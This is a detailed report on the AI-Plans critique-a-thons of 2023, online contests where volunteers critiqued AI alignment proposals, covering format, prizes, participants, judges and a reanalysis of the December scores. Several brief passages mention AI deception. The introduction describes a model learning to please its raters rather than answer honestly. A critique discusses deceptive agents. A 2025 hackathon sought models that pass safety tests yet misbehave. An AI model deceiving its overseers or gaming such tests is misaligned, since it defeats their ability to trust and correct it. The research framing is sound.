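# The AI-Plans critique-a-thons: format, participants, judges and results

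## The three events of 2023: purpose, money and participants

AI-Plans, a website founded by Kabir Kumar, ran three online contests called critique-a-thons in August, September and December 2023. Volunteers competed for small cash prizes by writing critiques of published proposals for making artificial intelligence safe.

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on examples and ratings instead of writing its goals down directly. A model that has learned to give answers its raters like can look exactly like one that has learned to answer honestly, at least while the raters can check the answers. Much of the research is about whether current methods would still work on systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

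AI-Plans uses "alignment plan" to mean any paper or post that proposes a way to make AI systems do what people intend. The eight plans in its *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, the results post for the December event, include an OpenAI paper on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, a 2018 simulation study of "silly rules", and an argument that formal proof is the only path to controllable AI. Of these three, only the last would ordinarily be called a plan. An early reader on LessWrong, the forum where Kumar introduced the site, anticipated this problem. The reader commented that most researchers investigate one narrow topic that might later serve a larger plan, and that a criticism of such work often amounts to "you assume X, and X may be false". The sensible response is then to find out whether X is true rather than to revise a plan.

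### The site and its ranking rule

AI-Plans collects these papers and posts in one place and lets users attach critiques to them. A critique is either a strength (a reason to think the plan helps with alignment) or a vulnerability (a reason to think it fails). Users vote on the critiques and never on the plan itself. As AI-Plans explained in a January 2024 application on Manifund, a funding platform, the plan's score follows from those votes:

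plan score = sum of the scores of its strengths − sum of the scores of its vulnerabilities

A plan with two strengths scoring 6 and 3 and one vulnerability scoring 4 would therefore score 5. A vote from a user whose own contributions have drawn many upvotes and few downvotes changes a critique's score more than a newcomer's vote does. A plan's author can choose critiques to address and post a new version.

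The ranking rule adds up scores instead of averaging them, so a much-discussed plan can move far up or down the list while a neglected one barely moves. New plans always start at the top, so a high position can mean either that people approve of a plan or that nobody has looked at it yet. The ranking is therefore of little use until people have written a good number of critiques, and the critique-a-thons were a way to get them written. The AI-Plans announcement for September describes the event as meant "to set a high starting bar for feedback on the site".

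The contests collected critiques as a way to find good plans. Kumar's tentative reason was that judging a plan is hard and can go wrong in many ways, whereas judging a criticism might be less complicated. The Manifund application added that writing a critique takes less effort than developing a plan, and voting on a critique takes even less, so a large crowd can contribute by voting. Kumar also said that the site had grown out of an idea for a hackathon to disprove alignment plans, which the contests resembled more closely than the website did.

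The same LessWrong reader raised two doubts about the scheme. The first was that weighted voting needs an initial group of voters with good judgement, and a new site has no obvious way to find one. The second was that many plans require more background than they seem to. Understanding one may take hours of conversation with its author, and a critic without that background will miss the point. Kumar replied to the second doubt that a serious proposal should be clear to its readers, and that if it is not, the lack of clarity is itself a vulnerability to post. This seems right as advice to authors, but it helps the site's readers less, because they cannot easily tell a critique that exposes an unclear plan from one that misreads a clear plan. The contests brought in outside judges, which at least gave some critiques a check that did not depend on who voted.

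### Dates, prizes and money

AI-Plans announced the first event on LessWrong as a ten-day contest with a $500 fund. It doubled every prize for the second. AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* set out the third event, which the organizers cut to three days. They split the fund between prizes for the best write-ups and prizes for the most critiques.

| | August 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
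|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–10 August | 17–27 September | 16–18 December |
| Length | 10 days | 11 days | 3 days, with critiques accepted beforehand |
| Prize fund | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Prizes | $200, $125, $75, and two of $50 | $400, $250, $150, and two of $100 | Write-ups: $400, $250, $150. Most critiques: $100, $60, $40 |
| Source of money | AI Safety Strategy | Private donor | Private donor |
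| Submissions | Over 40, of which 11 reached final form | Over 70 | No total found; 15 critiques published |

The top three prizes for written work stayed the same from September to December. The remaining $200 went to two honorable mentions in September, but in December it was awarded for the number of critiques submitted, not counting any voted below zero.

The sums were small, and AI-Plans had no outside money at the start. When it asked for the first $500 on Manifund, it described the site and the contest as "unfunded passion projects". A commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, suggested asking for more. Kumar replied that 13 people had already signed up with no prize on offer and that he wanted to maximize the chance of having any prize. He added that extra money might be better spent paying the researchers who judged.

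AI Safety Strategy supplied the $500. A private donor then gave £4,000 (about $5,000), of which $2,000 covered the September and December prizes and the rest went into developing the site. It is unclear when that gift arrived. In a second application, written after the September event, AI-Plans asked for $10,000, mostly to pay developers. It listed the original $500 as the only money it had received, although it had already promised another $1,000 in prizes. The Manifund transaction list for Kumar shows donations of $500, $5,000 and $370. The list names no donors, so the $5,000 may be the private donor's gift or separate money.

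### Who took part

Ten people joined the August event within hours of the announcement, and 20 had joined by the time it began. One of them was Seth Herd, a research associate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience at the University of Colorado Boulder, whom AI-Plans later listed as an adviser. Most entrants probably had less research experience than Herd. Entrants needed no credentials, and Kabir Kumar (2023) invited "people of any level of expertise" in *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-thon September 2023*.

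The December entrants are the easiest to identify, because the results post prints a name or pseudonym beside each critique:

- Alvin, with four critiques
- Lorenzo Venieri, Tetraspace, Sanyer, and the pair Momom2 and AIPanic, with two each
- Aayush, TheAntithesis, and the pair NicholasKees and janus, with one each

The eight entries list ten names. The results post credits the second-place critique of *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 proposal, to NicholasKees and janus, whom it also lists as the proposal's authors. The post doesn't make clear whether they critiqued their own proposal or were listed as the critics by mistake.

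On the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI-Plans also advertised the December event, three people replied that they were going, including Tetraspace. AI-Plans mentioned a possible in-person discussion stage in London and counted six people interested. The organizers also expected student societies from the universities of Edinburgh, Warwick and Victoria to join. The December results don't list affiliations, so it is unclear whether members of those societies took part.

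### Did the contests grow?

In the autumn of 2023, AI-Plans told potential funders that submissions had "grown by 75% with each round". There had been only two rounds by then, so the figure described a single increase, from over 40 submissions to over 70. Going from 40 to 70 is a 75% increase, but both numbers are rounded down, so the true increase could be anywhere from 45% (49 to 71) to 93% (41 to 79).

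Another 75% increase would have brought the December contest more than 120 submissions. That can't be ruled out without a December total, but the indirect evidence weighs against it. AI-Plans counted more than 150 critiques on the entire site in January 2024, and the first two contests had already produced more than 110 submissions. If the organizers posted all of those, only about 40 critiques remain for the December contest and everyone who used the site outside a contest. They may well not have posted them all. Kumar, in *Looking for judges for critiques of alignment plans*, reported that participants had refined the 40-odd August submissions into 11 finished critiques. If the organizers posted only the finished ones, more of the critiques on the site could have come from December. The closest comparison is probably between those 11 finished critiques and the 15 that AI-Plans published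 in December, an increase of about a third over two rounds, under different rules.

The number of submissions is a poor measure of how many people took part. In August and September each participant chose several plans and could label up to five points on each, so one person could account for ten or more. This may explain why, despite the growth figures, a commenter on the December announcement wrote that "engagement was very low in previous critique-a-thon", and that anyone with a few hours to spare could therefore make some easy money. The archived copy of the thread does not include the commenter's name. The remark deserves some weight because the commenter had taken part in the previous round, had helped AI-Plans before, and admitted to probably being biased towards optimism. The commenter also called the site "very rough" and said it might "fail to gain steam", but still recommended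 the event.

The December results support the commenter's point about the money, since three of the eight entries won a write-up prize. With such a high share of winners, it seems unlikely that many people were competing.

### After December 2023

The December results post invited new judges for a contest "held every 2 months", but the first two events of 2023 started about seven weeks apart, and the second and third started three months apart. No announcement or result of a fourth critique-a-thon has been found, in 2024 or later. The next event listed on LessWrong under Iknownothing, an older account of Kumar's, is a contest about law.

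That contest, announced in AI-Plans' *AI Law-a-Thon*, was scheduled for a single day, apparently in early 2024. It asked participants to propose policies that new technical results had made possible. It kept the critique-a-thons' central exercise, in which two people argue for and against a claim and then swap sides. A two-week event in December 2024 addressed who should be liable for harm done by AI. Its announcement, AI-Plans' *AI & Liability Ideathon* (2024), mentions the critique-a-thons only as events that Kumar had previously run.

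In 2025 AI-Plans moved from criticizing papers to testing models. It ran an alignment evaluations hackathon from 25 January to 2 February, in which teams built or attacked benchmarks meant to measure whether a model really holds the values its developers tried to give it. A second followed from 26 April to 3 May. For that event, AI-Plans' *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* (2025) describes a "red team" that looked for models that score well on safety tests and still misbehave, and a "blue team" that built tests to catch them. The event page lists 159 attendees and $150 in total prizes. Registration pages tend to overstate attendance, but the difference from ten named writers and a $1,000 fund is large enough to suggest that a lack of prize money was not what kept the critique-a-thons small.

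A five-week research program in August and September 2025 drew 298 sign-ups. In *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks* (2025), Kumar wrote that he had marketed it passably but run it "extremely badly". He said it started two weeks late because he had promised personal feedback to 300 applicants. An internal planning document, *Sponsorships*, puts the organizing team at 11 volunteers.

AI-Plans returned to law in October 2025 with a weekend event at the London Initiative for Safe AI, where each team paired a lawyer with a technical researcher (AI-Plans, 2025). The challenges covered who pays when a model fails and how to contest the terms by which large AI companies pass liability to their customers. AI-Plans' page for the event, *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, lists 140 attendees. In *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, the event's organizer, Katalina, vouched for AI-Plans by citing the judges of the December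 2023 critique-a-thon, which suggests that the critique-a-thon still carried some prestige nearly two years later.

Kumar appears to have pursued the legal approach since then. In an undated post on *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, probably written in 2026, he advertised for a co-founder and described AI-Plans' work as making courses that help companies' lawyers sue AI developers and negotiate better contracts with them. He expected this to make it harder for the developers to raise money and fund training runs. AI-Plans would still do occasional alignment research, as "a much lower priority", but he did not mention critiques of alignment plans.

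## How participants produced a critique, and what the organizers changed

Participants in the August event first spent two days combining published research with their own ideas into a list of common ways alignment plans fail, which AI-Plans called the Broad List of Vulnerabilities. On 3 and 4 August, each participant chose a few plans and labeled up to five vulnerabilities on each. For every label, they had to give evidence from the plan and a percentage showing how confident they were that the label applied.

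Participants spent the next four days arguing in pairs, with one partner defending a proposed vulnerability and the other questioning it. They swapped sides on the 6th and changed partners on the 8th, the last day of arguing, which left no time to swap sides with the new partner. On the final two days, partners checked each other's reasoning for faulty logic or missing evidence. The organizers had warned in their announcement, *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon*, that a vague criticism would count for less than an exact one that somebody could assess or refute.

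### The Broad List of Vulnerabilities

Kumar reported during the event that several people had found the list useful and wondered why nobody had made one before. Some of the list's wording may survive in the December critiques. TheAntithesis and Tetraspace both criticized a DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences and began with the same sentence, which objects to "reward functions that do not accurately reflect human values". That objection would fit many training methods, and it reads like a checklist entry. The sentence could also be the heading of a critique already on the site that each of them developed in their own way.

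A list like this helps newcomers who don't yet know what tends to go wrong. But it can supply an objection before the reader has understood the plan, and a general enough objection can be made against almost any plan. Requiring evidence from the plan was the main protection against this.

In September participants improved the list and began a companion list of strengths. The organizers suggested six essays and papers as sources of ideas, including a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and an essay on how various plans miss the hard parts of the problem.

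### From ten days to three

| | August | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Participants wrote a list of vulnerabilities | They improved it and added a list of strengths | No stage for this |
| First critiques | Up to five vulnerabilities per plan, with evidence and a confidence percentage | Up to five strengths or vulnerabilities per plan, on the same terms | Any number of strengths or vulnerabilities, posted on the site by 16 December |
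| Discussion | Two partners, with one swap of sides | Two partners, with a swap of sides for each | One partner, with one swap of sides |
| Review of a partner's reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write-up | At the end | One after each partner | One, on the last day |

The September change probably followed from a change to the site. In *AI-Plans.com a contributable compendium*, the LessWrong post that introduced AI-Plans, Kumar had proposed ranking plans by the total score of the criticisms against them, with the lowest total at the top. After the August event, he told a commenter that the site now counted strengths as well, so people needed to write some.

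The September event had the most thorough planned process of the three. Participants were supposed to discuss each point with two partners, with a full swap and a written summary each time. But the announcement scheduled the second round of discussion and the review stage for the same two days, 24 and 25 September, and nothing for the last two days of the event. The review was probably meant for the 26th and 27th.

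In December the organizers separated posting critiques from refining them. Each pair chose a plan that already had critiques on the site, so a pair could spend both days of the discussion stage arguing about a point that neither had written. The instructions no longer asked for a confidence percentage. A few published critiques include a rating of importance instead. TheAntithesis, for example, gave one point 30 out of 100 "for solving alignment". A reader deciding what to fix would want both ratings, because a critic can be nearly certain of a flaw that hardly matters.

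### Why partners swapped sides

The organizers first said only that debate would strengthen the critiques. By December they had a more specific reason, that swapping sides reduces the disadvantage of knowing little about a topic. AI-Plans explained that a participant whose opponent raises an unfamiliar point can use it the next day, hear the best replies, and then decide whether to include it in the write-up.

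This is a sensible way to share knowledge within a pair, and it suits a contest open to people of any level of expertise, but it can't add knowledge that neither partner has. If both partners misread the plan in the same way, their arguments for and against it will rest on the same mistake. Working with a second partner in September gave some protection against this, but the organizers dropped that step in December.

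Swapping may also have affected how people wrote. In the December critique of the formal-proof plan, Alvin first objects that proofs about the real world rest on simplifications, then argues that proofs are still the firmest guarantee available, then returns to the objection. This is roughly how one would expect someone who had argued both sides to write, although some people write like this anyway.

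### Paying for quantity

A fifth of the December prize money went to whoever posted the most critiques, not counting any with a net score below zero. This filter was weak because a critique with no votes still counted, and on a small site that could easily be most of them. The easiest way to win was to split one observation into several critiques, or to post the same general vulnerability on many plans. Participants also had a reason to downvote their rivals' critiques. Kumar's original design for the site had considered how to detect users who upvote one another, but not rivals who downvote one another.

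The prize still had some merit, because the ranking was of little use until more plans had critiques, and the discussion stage needed critiques to discuss. The previous participant who promised newcomers "easy money" also thought that almost any contribution would improve the site as it was, if only by helping to "filter out the obvious failures". The write-up prizes were worth four times as much in total, so the organizers were not paying mainly for volume. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger, because the results post lists winners only for the write-ups.

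### One critique and its expansion

The December results include a short critique by Aayush and a longer version of it by Sanyer, so readers can see what the extra work added. Both critique *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), a paper about social rules. It calls a rule "important" if one person's obedience directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with a dress code. The paper's simulations suggest that having many silly rules helps a group when the rules take little effort to follow, because each one gives members another chance to see whether the people around them still punish violations.

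Aayush objected that the paper ignores deceptive agents, which could follow the silly rules to look cooperative and then break the important ones undetected. Aayush expected including deception to change the paper's conclusions "quite a bit".

The simulation has a group of 100 agents, each permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher. Punishers signal what they are, which slightly lowers their payoff, and everyone sees the signals. Agents meet in random pairs, with one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. A "scofflaw" from outside the group obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 when the scofflaw doesn't. Staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than about half the bystanders are punishers, and agents leave when they no longer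 believe that.

Silly rules speed up the learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues lowered the agents' confidence in a group whose enforcement worked. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and signaling reduced agents' payoffs only slightly, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 timesteps. Where silly rules were rarer, the groups that survived first lost most of their members. When enforcement really had failed, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

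Aayush was right that the simulation has no deception, but the example doesn't fit. Silly rules in this model give members information about bystanders, not about whether the person obeying the rule is trustworthy, and the scofflaw has no reputation to protect. The relevant deception would be a bystander signaling a willingness to punish and then not punishing. The paper assumes this doesn't happen, citing an earlier result that signaling can stop non-punishers from free-riding. A critique of that assumption would have been much harder to answer.

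Sanyer's version also falls short. It is about 30 words longer and repeats Aayush's objection, example and statement of evidence word for word. It adds a paragraph on why deception matters, a reference to a survey of AI deception, and a remark that the point could also be read as a direction for future research. Sanyer also dropped the prediction that deception would change the conclusions, which was the most testable claim in the original.

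Two judges scored both versions, and neither preferred Sanyer's longer one. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI unit at the French organization EffiSciences, gave Aayush 7 for accuracy and 5 for communication, and gave Sanyer 6 and 4. He thought Aayush's critique was "probably missing the point of the paper". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave each version a single mark of 3 and called both shallow. A third judge, Peter S. Park, scored Aayush's but declined to score Sanyer's because it cited a survey he had co-written. Two judges are a small sample, and Segerie's one-point differences may mean little, but there is no obvious reason in the text for them to have scored the longer version higher.

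Sanyer's other critique of the paper named a strength, which was that researchers could adapt the simulation to other kinds of agent, such as language models or agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) had already applied the idea to reinforcement learning with several agents more than three years earlier. The December procedure had no step for looking up follow-up work, but a quick search would have let Sanyer discuss these results instead of only suggesting the adaptation. The later *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can pick up 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, purely from interactions in a community that enforces them.

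### Ruby's objections

In the LessWrong thread under *AI-Plans.com a contributable compendium*, a user called Ruby doubted that outsiders could understand many plans. Ruby cited a plan by "Paul", presumably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. By one person's account, it took many hours of talking to him to understand the plan even fairly well. Ruby was also unsure that a 200-page document on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information a model holds internally, had fully conveyed its ideas. Ruby suggested that authors list what readers need to know beforehand, and predicted that many authors would find that the criticisms "miss the point and are kind of annoying".

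Participants had little chance to acquire this kind of background during the contests. In August they had two days to read and label several plans. The organizers didn't ask participants to talk to a plan's author at any stage, and intended to send feedback to researchers only afterwards.

Kumar's reply, that an unclear plan is poorly communicated, covers some of these cases but not the silly-rules paper, which sets out its simulation in numbered steps. Aayush's example went wrong even though the description was clear. This isn't quite Ruby's problem either, because the paper alone is enough to show where the example fails. The missing step was probably closer reading, which is easier to arrange than hours of conversation. An organizer could, for instance, have required each pair to describe the plan's mechanism before criticizing it.

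The site's original design would also have made a mistaken criticism hard to remove. When an author posted a new version of a plan, any criticism the author had not chosen to address would carry over automatically, on the assumption that the author had no solution to it. An author who thought a criticism was wrong would have had no obvious recourse except to hope that other users voted it down.

Ruby also objected that "plan" and "criticism" are the wrong categories for research on narrow questions, and suggested trying to fit the MIRI dialogues, a series of long discussions about alignment, into the site's format as a test. Kumar's addition of strengths helped a little, because a narrow paper could now get credit for what it did. The silly-rules critiques still suggest that Ruby's objection was right. In a remark about future research, Sanyer concedes that the "vulnerability" is really an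 open question.

### What the organizers said they had learned

When Austin Chen approved the first request for prize money on Manifund, he wrote that he was curious what the retrospective would show. No retrospective by the organizers has turned up for any of the three events. Kumar's reply to Chen praised the critiques and the Broad List of Vulnerabilities, and the later funding applications are similarly positive. Before August, the organizers had said the event might fail because of low participation or poor submissions. By the autumn, in *AI-Plans.com*, they thought the most likely cause of failure was a sudden health crisis in the team. In *AI-Plans.com* (2024), they called the contests "highly successful" and described the list of vulnerabilities as a useful side effect. They didn't mention any problems with the format.

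The only lessons the organizers stated were that the list was useful and that swapping sides helps people who know less. Any others have to be guessed from what they changed. Cutting the event from ten days to three suggests that the long format was too much for volunteers, which would fit the complaint about low engagement and the small number of August critiques that reached final form (11 of 40-odd). The organizers may equally have wanted a short event before Christmas. The quantity prize suggests that they thought the site still had too few critiques.

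The organizers seem to have been happy with both swapping and counting, because they reused both in the law contest that followed. AI-Plans planned to announce every 15 minutes who had found the most technical breakthroughs with possible policy uses. Pairs then had two hours to debate a policy, and could conclude that nobody should adopt it. When a commenter apparently objected to the contest's whole approach, Kumar, posting as Iknownothing, replied that people on the "Against" side could argue that in the debate stage.

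## How the critiques were judged and ranked

AI-Plans told the December participants that judges would score only the write-up, not the discussion behind it. The August announcement had set out five criteria for the judges:

- Accuracy: the critique represents the plan correctly.
- Precision: it identifies a specific problem.
- Communication: it is clear and concise, with little specialist language.
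- Evidence: it relies on reasoning and objective evidence instead of speculation.
- Novelty: it raises an issue that others haven't already covered.

The August timetable gave a slightly different list of criteria (accuracy, evidence, insight and communication), which the organizers reused in September. In December most judges scored each critique out of ten, separately for accuracy and communication. They could reward good evidence under accuracy, but neither score clearly covered novelty, so a familiar objection could do well on both if it was clearly explained.

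No December definition of the two marks has been found, nor any guidance on what a 5 meant. Under the August definition, "accuracy" means describing the plan correctly, but a judge could easily take it to mean that the objection is true. A critique that describes a plan correctly but raises a false objection might deserve a 9 under the first reading and a 2 under the second.

### The judges

The August panel was to consist mainly of the organizers and people they knew. Kabir Kumar planned to judge with members of his team, including a quality-assurance specialist and Azai, who had a background in mathematics. DragonGod, a master's student in theoretical computer science, would also judge, and Jonathan Ng, an independent alignment researcher, would look at some of the critiques. Peter S. Park, a postdoc in the physicist Max Tegmark's lab at MIT, agreed to join before the event began.

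The organizers had allowed one week for judging, but they still needed help after the event, so Kabir Kumar publicly invited anyone interested to help judge the 11 finalized critiques. By then Park, some independent researchers and Aishwarya G, a facilitator of an AI governance course at the training organization BlueDot Impact, had already helped. For the September event, the organizers allowed two weeks and promised "selected experts", but no list of its judges has been found.

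The December judges were better known. AI-Plans announced Nate Soares, Park, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar. Kabir Kumar, the site's founder, posting as Iknownothing, added that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would judge communication. The results don't list Miles as a judge or include any marks from him. The fifth judge listed is an anonymous researcher at a major lab.

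AI-Plans had named Park and Segerie as advisers in a funding application that autumn. They may have wanted the site to do well, but this gave them no obvious reason to prefer one entrant to another. The judges also saw the critiques without names, a sensible precaution in a small community. But *Cyborgism* may have been critiqued by its own writers, as the credit says, and if so, anonymity kept the judges from knowing that they were scoring a self-assessment.

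Park declined to score Alvin's critique of the formal-proof plan, which Park's postdoctoral mentor, Tegmark, had co-written. He also declined to score Sanyer's expanded silly-rules critique, which cited the survey Park had co-written. Research on peer review supports such caution. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) found that authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rated reviews that favored accepting their own paper 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than comparable reviews that favored rejecting it.

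But the recusals also affected the scores, because nobody replaced Park. Sanyer's mean was 4.333 and Aayush's was 5.8. Without Park's marks of 9 and 5, Aayush's mean would have been 5.0. More than half of the gap between the two nearly identical critiques therefore arose because Park scored only one of them.

### The scores and the official places

The organizers ranked the critiques by the mean of all the marks each one received. Averaging the marks given in the results reproduces all 15 published means.

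| Critic | Plan | Mean score | Judges | Official place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenzo Venieri | Learning from human preferences: a general paradigm (DeepMind) | 7.5 | 5 | 1st |
| NicholasKees and janus | Cyborgism | 6.9 | 3 | 2nd |
| Alvin | Path-specific objectives, vulnerability (DeepMind and Oxford) | 6.7 | 3 | |
| Alvin | Path-specific objectives, strength | 6.4 | 3 | |
| Momom2 and AIPanic | Weak-to-strong generalization (OpenAI) | 6.286 | 4 | 3rd |
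| Lorenzo Venieri | Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | 6.125 | 2 | |
| Sanyer | Silly rules, strength | 6 | 3 | |
| Aayush | Silly rules, deception | 5.8 | 3 | |
| Alvin | Formal proof (Tegmark and Omohundro) | 5.5 | 2 | |
| Sanyer | Silly rules, deception expanded | 4.333 | 2 | |
| Momom2 and AIPanic | Constitutional AI | 4.1 | 3 | |
| TheAntithesis | Nash learning from human feedback (DeepMind) | 4 | 2 | |
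| Alvin | Silly rules, strength | 3.8 | 3 | |
| Tetraspace | Weak-to-strong generalization | 3.583 | 4 | |
| Tetraspace | Nash learning from human feedback | 2.5 | 2 | |

Venieri's winning critique was the only one that all five judges scored. Ramana Kumar gave it 9 and 9, Park 8.5 and 9, Segerie 8 and 5, Soares a single 5, and the anonymous judge 5 and 9:

(9 + 9 + 8.5 + 9 + 8 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 9) / 9 = 67.5 / 9 = 7.5

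The mean scores support the first two placings but not the third. The organizers gave third place to Momom2 and AIPanic for "the third highest mean score of 6.286", although Alvin's two critiques of path-specific objectives scored 6.7 and 6.4 in the same results. By the stated rule, Alvin should have come third and Momom2 and AIPanic fifth.

Some obvious alternative rules don't produce the official places either. A limit of one prize per entrant would not have excluded Alvin, who won nothing for writing. A minimum number of judges that excluded Alvin's critique would also have excluded the second-placed one, since each had three. Averaging the scores of each entrant's critiques would have put NicholasKees and janus first and Aayush third. No correction or explanation has turned up in Kabir Kumar's LessWrong comments as Iknownothing or elsewhere.

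### How much the ranking depends on the judges

Even a correctly sorted list would have been flawed, because the mean gave judges unequal weight. Soares usually gave one overall rating where the others gave two marks, so his opinion counted half as much as each of theirs. Averaging each judge's marks first, and then averaging across judges, fixes this. Venieri's winning critique then falls to 7.25 and the *Cyborgism* critique to 6.58, but they remain first and second. Venieri's critique of Constitutional AI comes third with 6.125, ahead of Alvin's vulnerability critique with 5.92 and the critique officially placed third with 5.75.

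That new third place is doubtful because Venieri's critique of Constitutional AI is the only one of the 15 that Soares didn't score. Soares's marks for the other 14 average 2.5, and if he had given Venieri's critique that mark, its score would have dropped to 4.92.

*Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) illustrates this problem, known as miscalibration, with a paper that gets 8 out of 10 from a lenient reviewer and 2 from a strict one. Alvin's strength critique of path-specific objectives got nearly the same split, with two 8s from Park and a 2 from Soares. The judges' average scores per critique were 7.65 for Ramana Kumar, 7.14 for Park, 5.42 for Segerie, 4.83 for the anonymous judge and 2.5 for Soares. The judges scored different critiques, so these averages reflect both how strict each judge was and how good the critiques were, but the differences are large.

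A simple way to adjust for the judges' differing generosity is to measure how far each critique scored above or below each judge's own average. The official third-placed critique scored 1.35 above Ramana Kumar's average, 1.58 above Segerie's and 0.17 above the anonymous judge's, but 0.5 below Soares's, for an average difference of +0.65. Alvin's vulnerability critique averaged only +0.15, because two of its three judges were the generous ones.

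| Critique | Published mean | Judges weighted equally | Points above judges' own averages | Mean without Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri, human preferences | 7.5 | 7.25 | +1.74 | 7.81 |
| NicholasKees and janus, Cyborgism | 6.9 | 6.58 | +1.56 | 7.38 |
| Alvin, path-specific vulnerability | 6.7 | 5.92 | +0.15 | 7.88 |
| Alvin, path-specific strength | 6.4 | 5.67 | −0.10 | 7.5 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic, weak-to-strong | 6.286 | 5.75 | +0.65 | 7.0 |
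| Venieri, Constitutional AI | 6.125 | 6.125 | −0.16 | 6.125 |
| Alvin, formal proof | 5.5 | 4.13 | +0.16 | 8.25 |

Adjusting for the judges' severity puts the official top three in the official order. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) describes a version that also divides by the spread of each reviewer's scores, and this gives the same top three. So does a least-squares fit that estimates the judges' severity and the critiques' quality together, which partly corrects for judges having read different critiques. The organizers gave the unadjusted mean as their reason, so these adjustments don't explain their decision. The adjustments do suggest that Momom2 and AIPanic had a reasonable claim to third place, though on different grounds.

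Leaving out Soares's scores changes the ranking much more. Alvin's formal-proof critique, which Soares gave 0, rises from ninth to first with a mean of 8.25, and Alvin takes three of the top four places. But that 8.25 comes from Segerie alone, because Park recused himself and the other two judges didn't score the critique.

The two judges' difference in severity can't explain a gap this wide. The least-squares fit estimates that Segerie scores the same critique about three points higher than Soares, but here their scores differed by more than eight. They disagreed about whether the critique was any good, and averaging 8.25 and 0 gives a middling score that reflects neither judge's opinion.

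The ranking also depends on which marks are counted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) discusses "commensuration bias", in which reviewers combine the same criteria into different overall ratings because they care about different things. Soares gave a single rating, and nobody can tell how much weight, if any, he gave to communication. For the other judges, communication made up exactly half of the organizers' average. If the communication marks are dropped and Soares's rating is counted as his accuracy mark, the *Cyborgism* critique wins by 7.17 to 7.10, and the critique officially ranked third falls to seventh.

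### Were these judges unusually inconsistent?

The NeurIPS study is a useful comparison because a peer review, like a critique, is a short written assessment of somebody else's paper. Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings of reviews. When two evaluators had rated the same two reviews, they put them in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, ignoring ties and depending on which score was compared. Random scoring would give 50%.

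The same test, applied to each December judge's average mark for a critique, gives 36 reversals in 100 comparisons. This is somewhat worse than at NeurIPS, but 11 of the 36 come from the formal-proof critique, which was Segerie's favorite and Soares's least favorite. Without it, the rate is 28%. These percentages are rough because the comparisons overlap heavily, but the panel seems to have been about as inconsistent as conference reviewers.

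Goldberg and colleagues also modeled each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = quality of the review + evaluator's severity or leniency + noise

They estimated that the variance of the noise was about 1.5 times that of quality. For evaluators who weren't the paper's authors, the variance of severity was a little under half that of quality. On those figures, real quality would account for only about a third of the variation in single ratings and about 61% of the variation in averages of three ratings from different evaluators. The December contest had fewer entries and a different scale, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but most of its critiques had two or three judges. The gap of 0.3 between Alvin's two critiques of path-specific objectives is far too small to mean much.

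Judges can also be swayed by things other than quality, such as length. In a randomized trial with 458 evaluators, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, which raised their average length from 268 words to 755 and their average rating from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. There is little sign of this in the December results. The longer critique of Constitutional AI scored 4.1 and the much shorter one 6.125, and Sanyer's expansion of Aayush's critique didn't help either. With so few critiques, though, a small preference for length would be easy to miss.

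### What a fairer contest would need

The best change would be to have the same judges score every entry. A harsh judge would then lower every critique's score by roughly the same amount, without changing the order. Based on the NeurIPS estimates, quality would account for about 77% of the variation in averages from the same five judges. Using the same judges throughout looks feasible for a contest of this size, at least for the finalists, since Soares scored 14 of the 15 published critiques and Segerie scored 13, although the anonymous judge scored three.

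Larger contests can't ask this of everyone, but they can assign more judges to the entries competing for prizes. A 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism received 341 submissions. Each got at least two votes from the panel, and those that won the larger prizes got at least four. AI-Plans could have done something similar by sending its top six or seven critiques to any judge who hadn't yet read them. A reserve judge could have replaced Park on the two critiques he declined.

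When judges score different entries, the organizers need to adjust for how harshly each judge scores, which requires planning for some entries to be scored by more than one judge. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where different groups of reviewers handle different topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most favored topics and 6.6% in the five least favored. The typical gap between two topics was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. The data can't show which papers were better, but they do show that similar average scores led to different decisions depending on the topic. Xu and colleagues argue that organizers can't assume scores from different groups of reviewers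 are equivalent, and need to design the process to make them so or check whether they are.

In December, the judges scored too few of the same critiques for an adjustment to be very reliable. Ramana Kumar and Park had only three in common, and Park and the anonymous judge had only one. An adjustment also assumes that a strict judge is equally strict about everything, and Soares's 0 for the formal-proof critique makes that doubtful.

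The remaining fixes would have taken almost no effort. The organizers could have asked every judge for the same marks, defined "accuracy", and announced before judging how they would combine the scores. They could also have sorted the final means in a spreadsheet, which would have exposed the discrepancy over third place before they announced the winners.

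## What the December 2023 critiques argued and how judges answered

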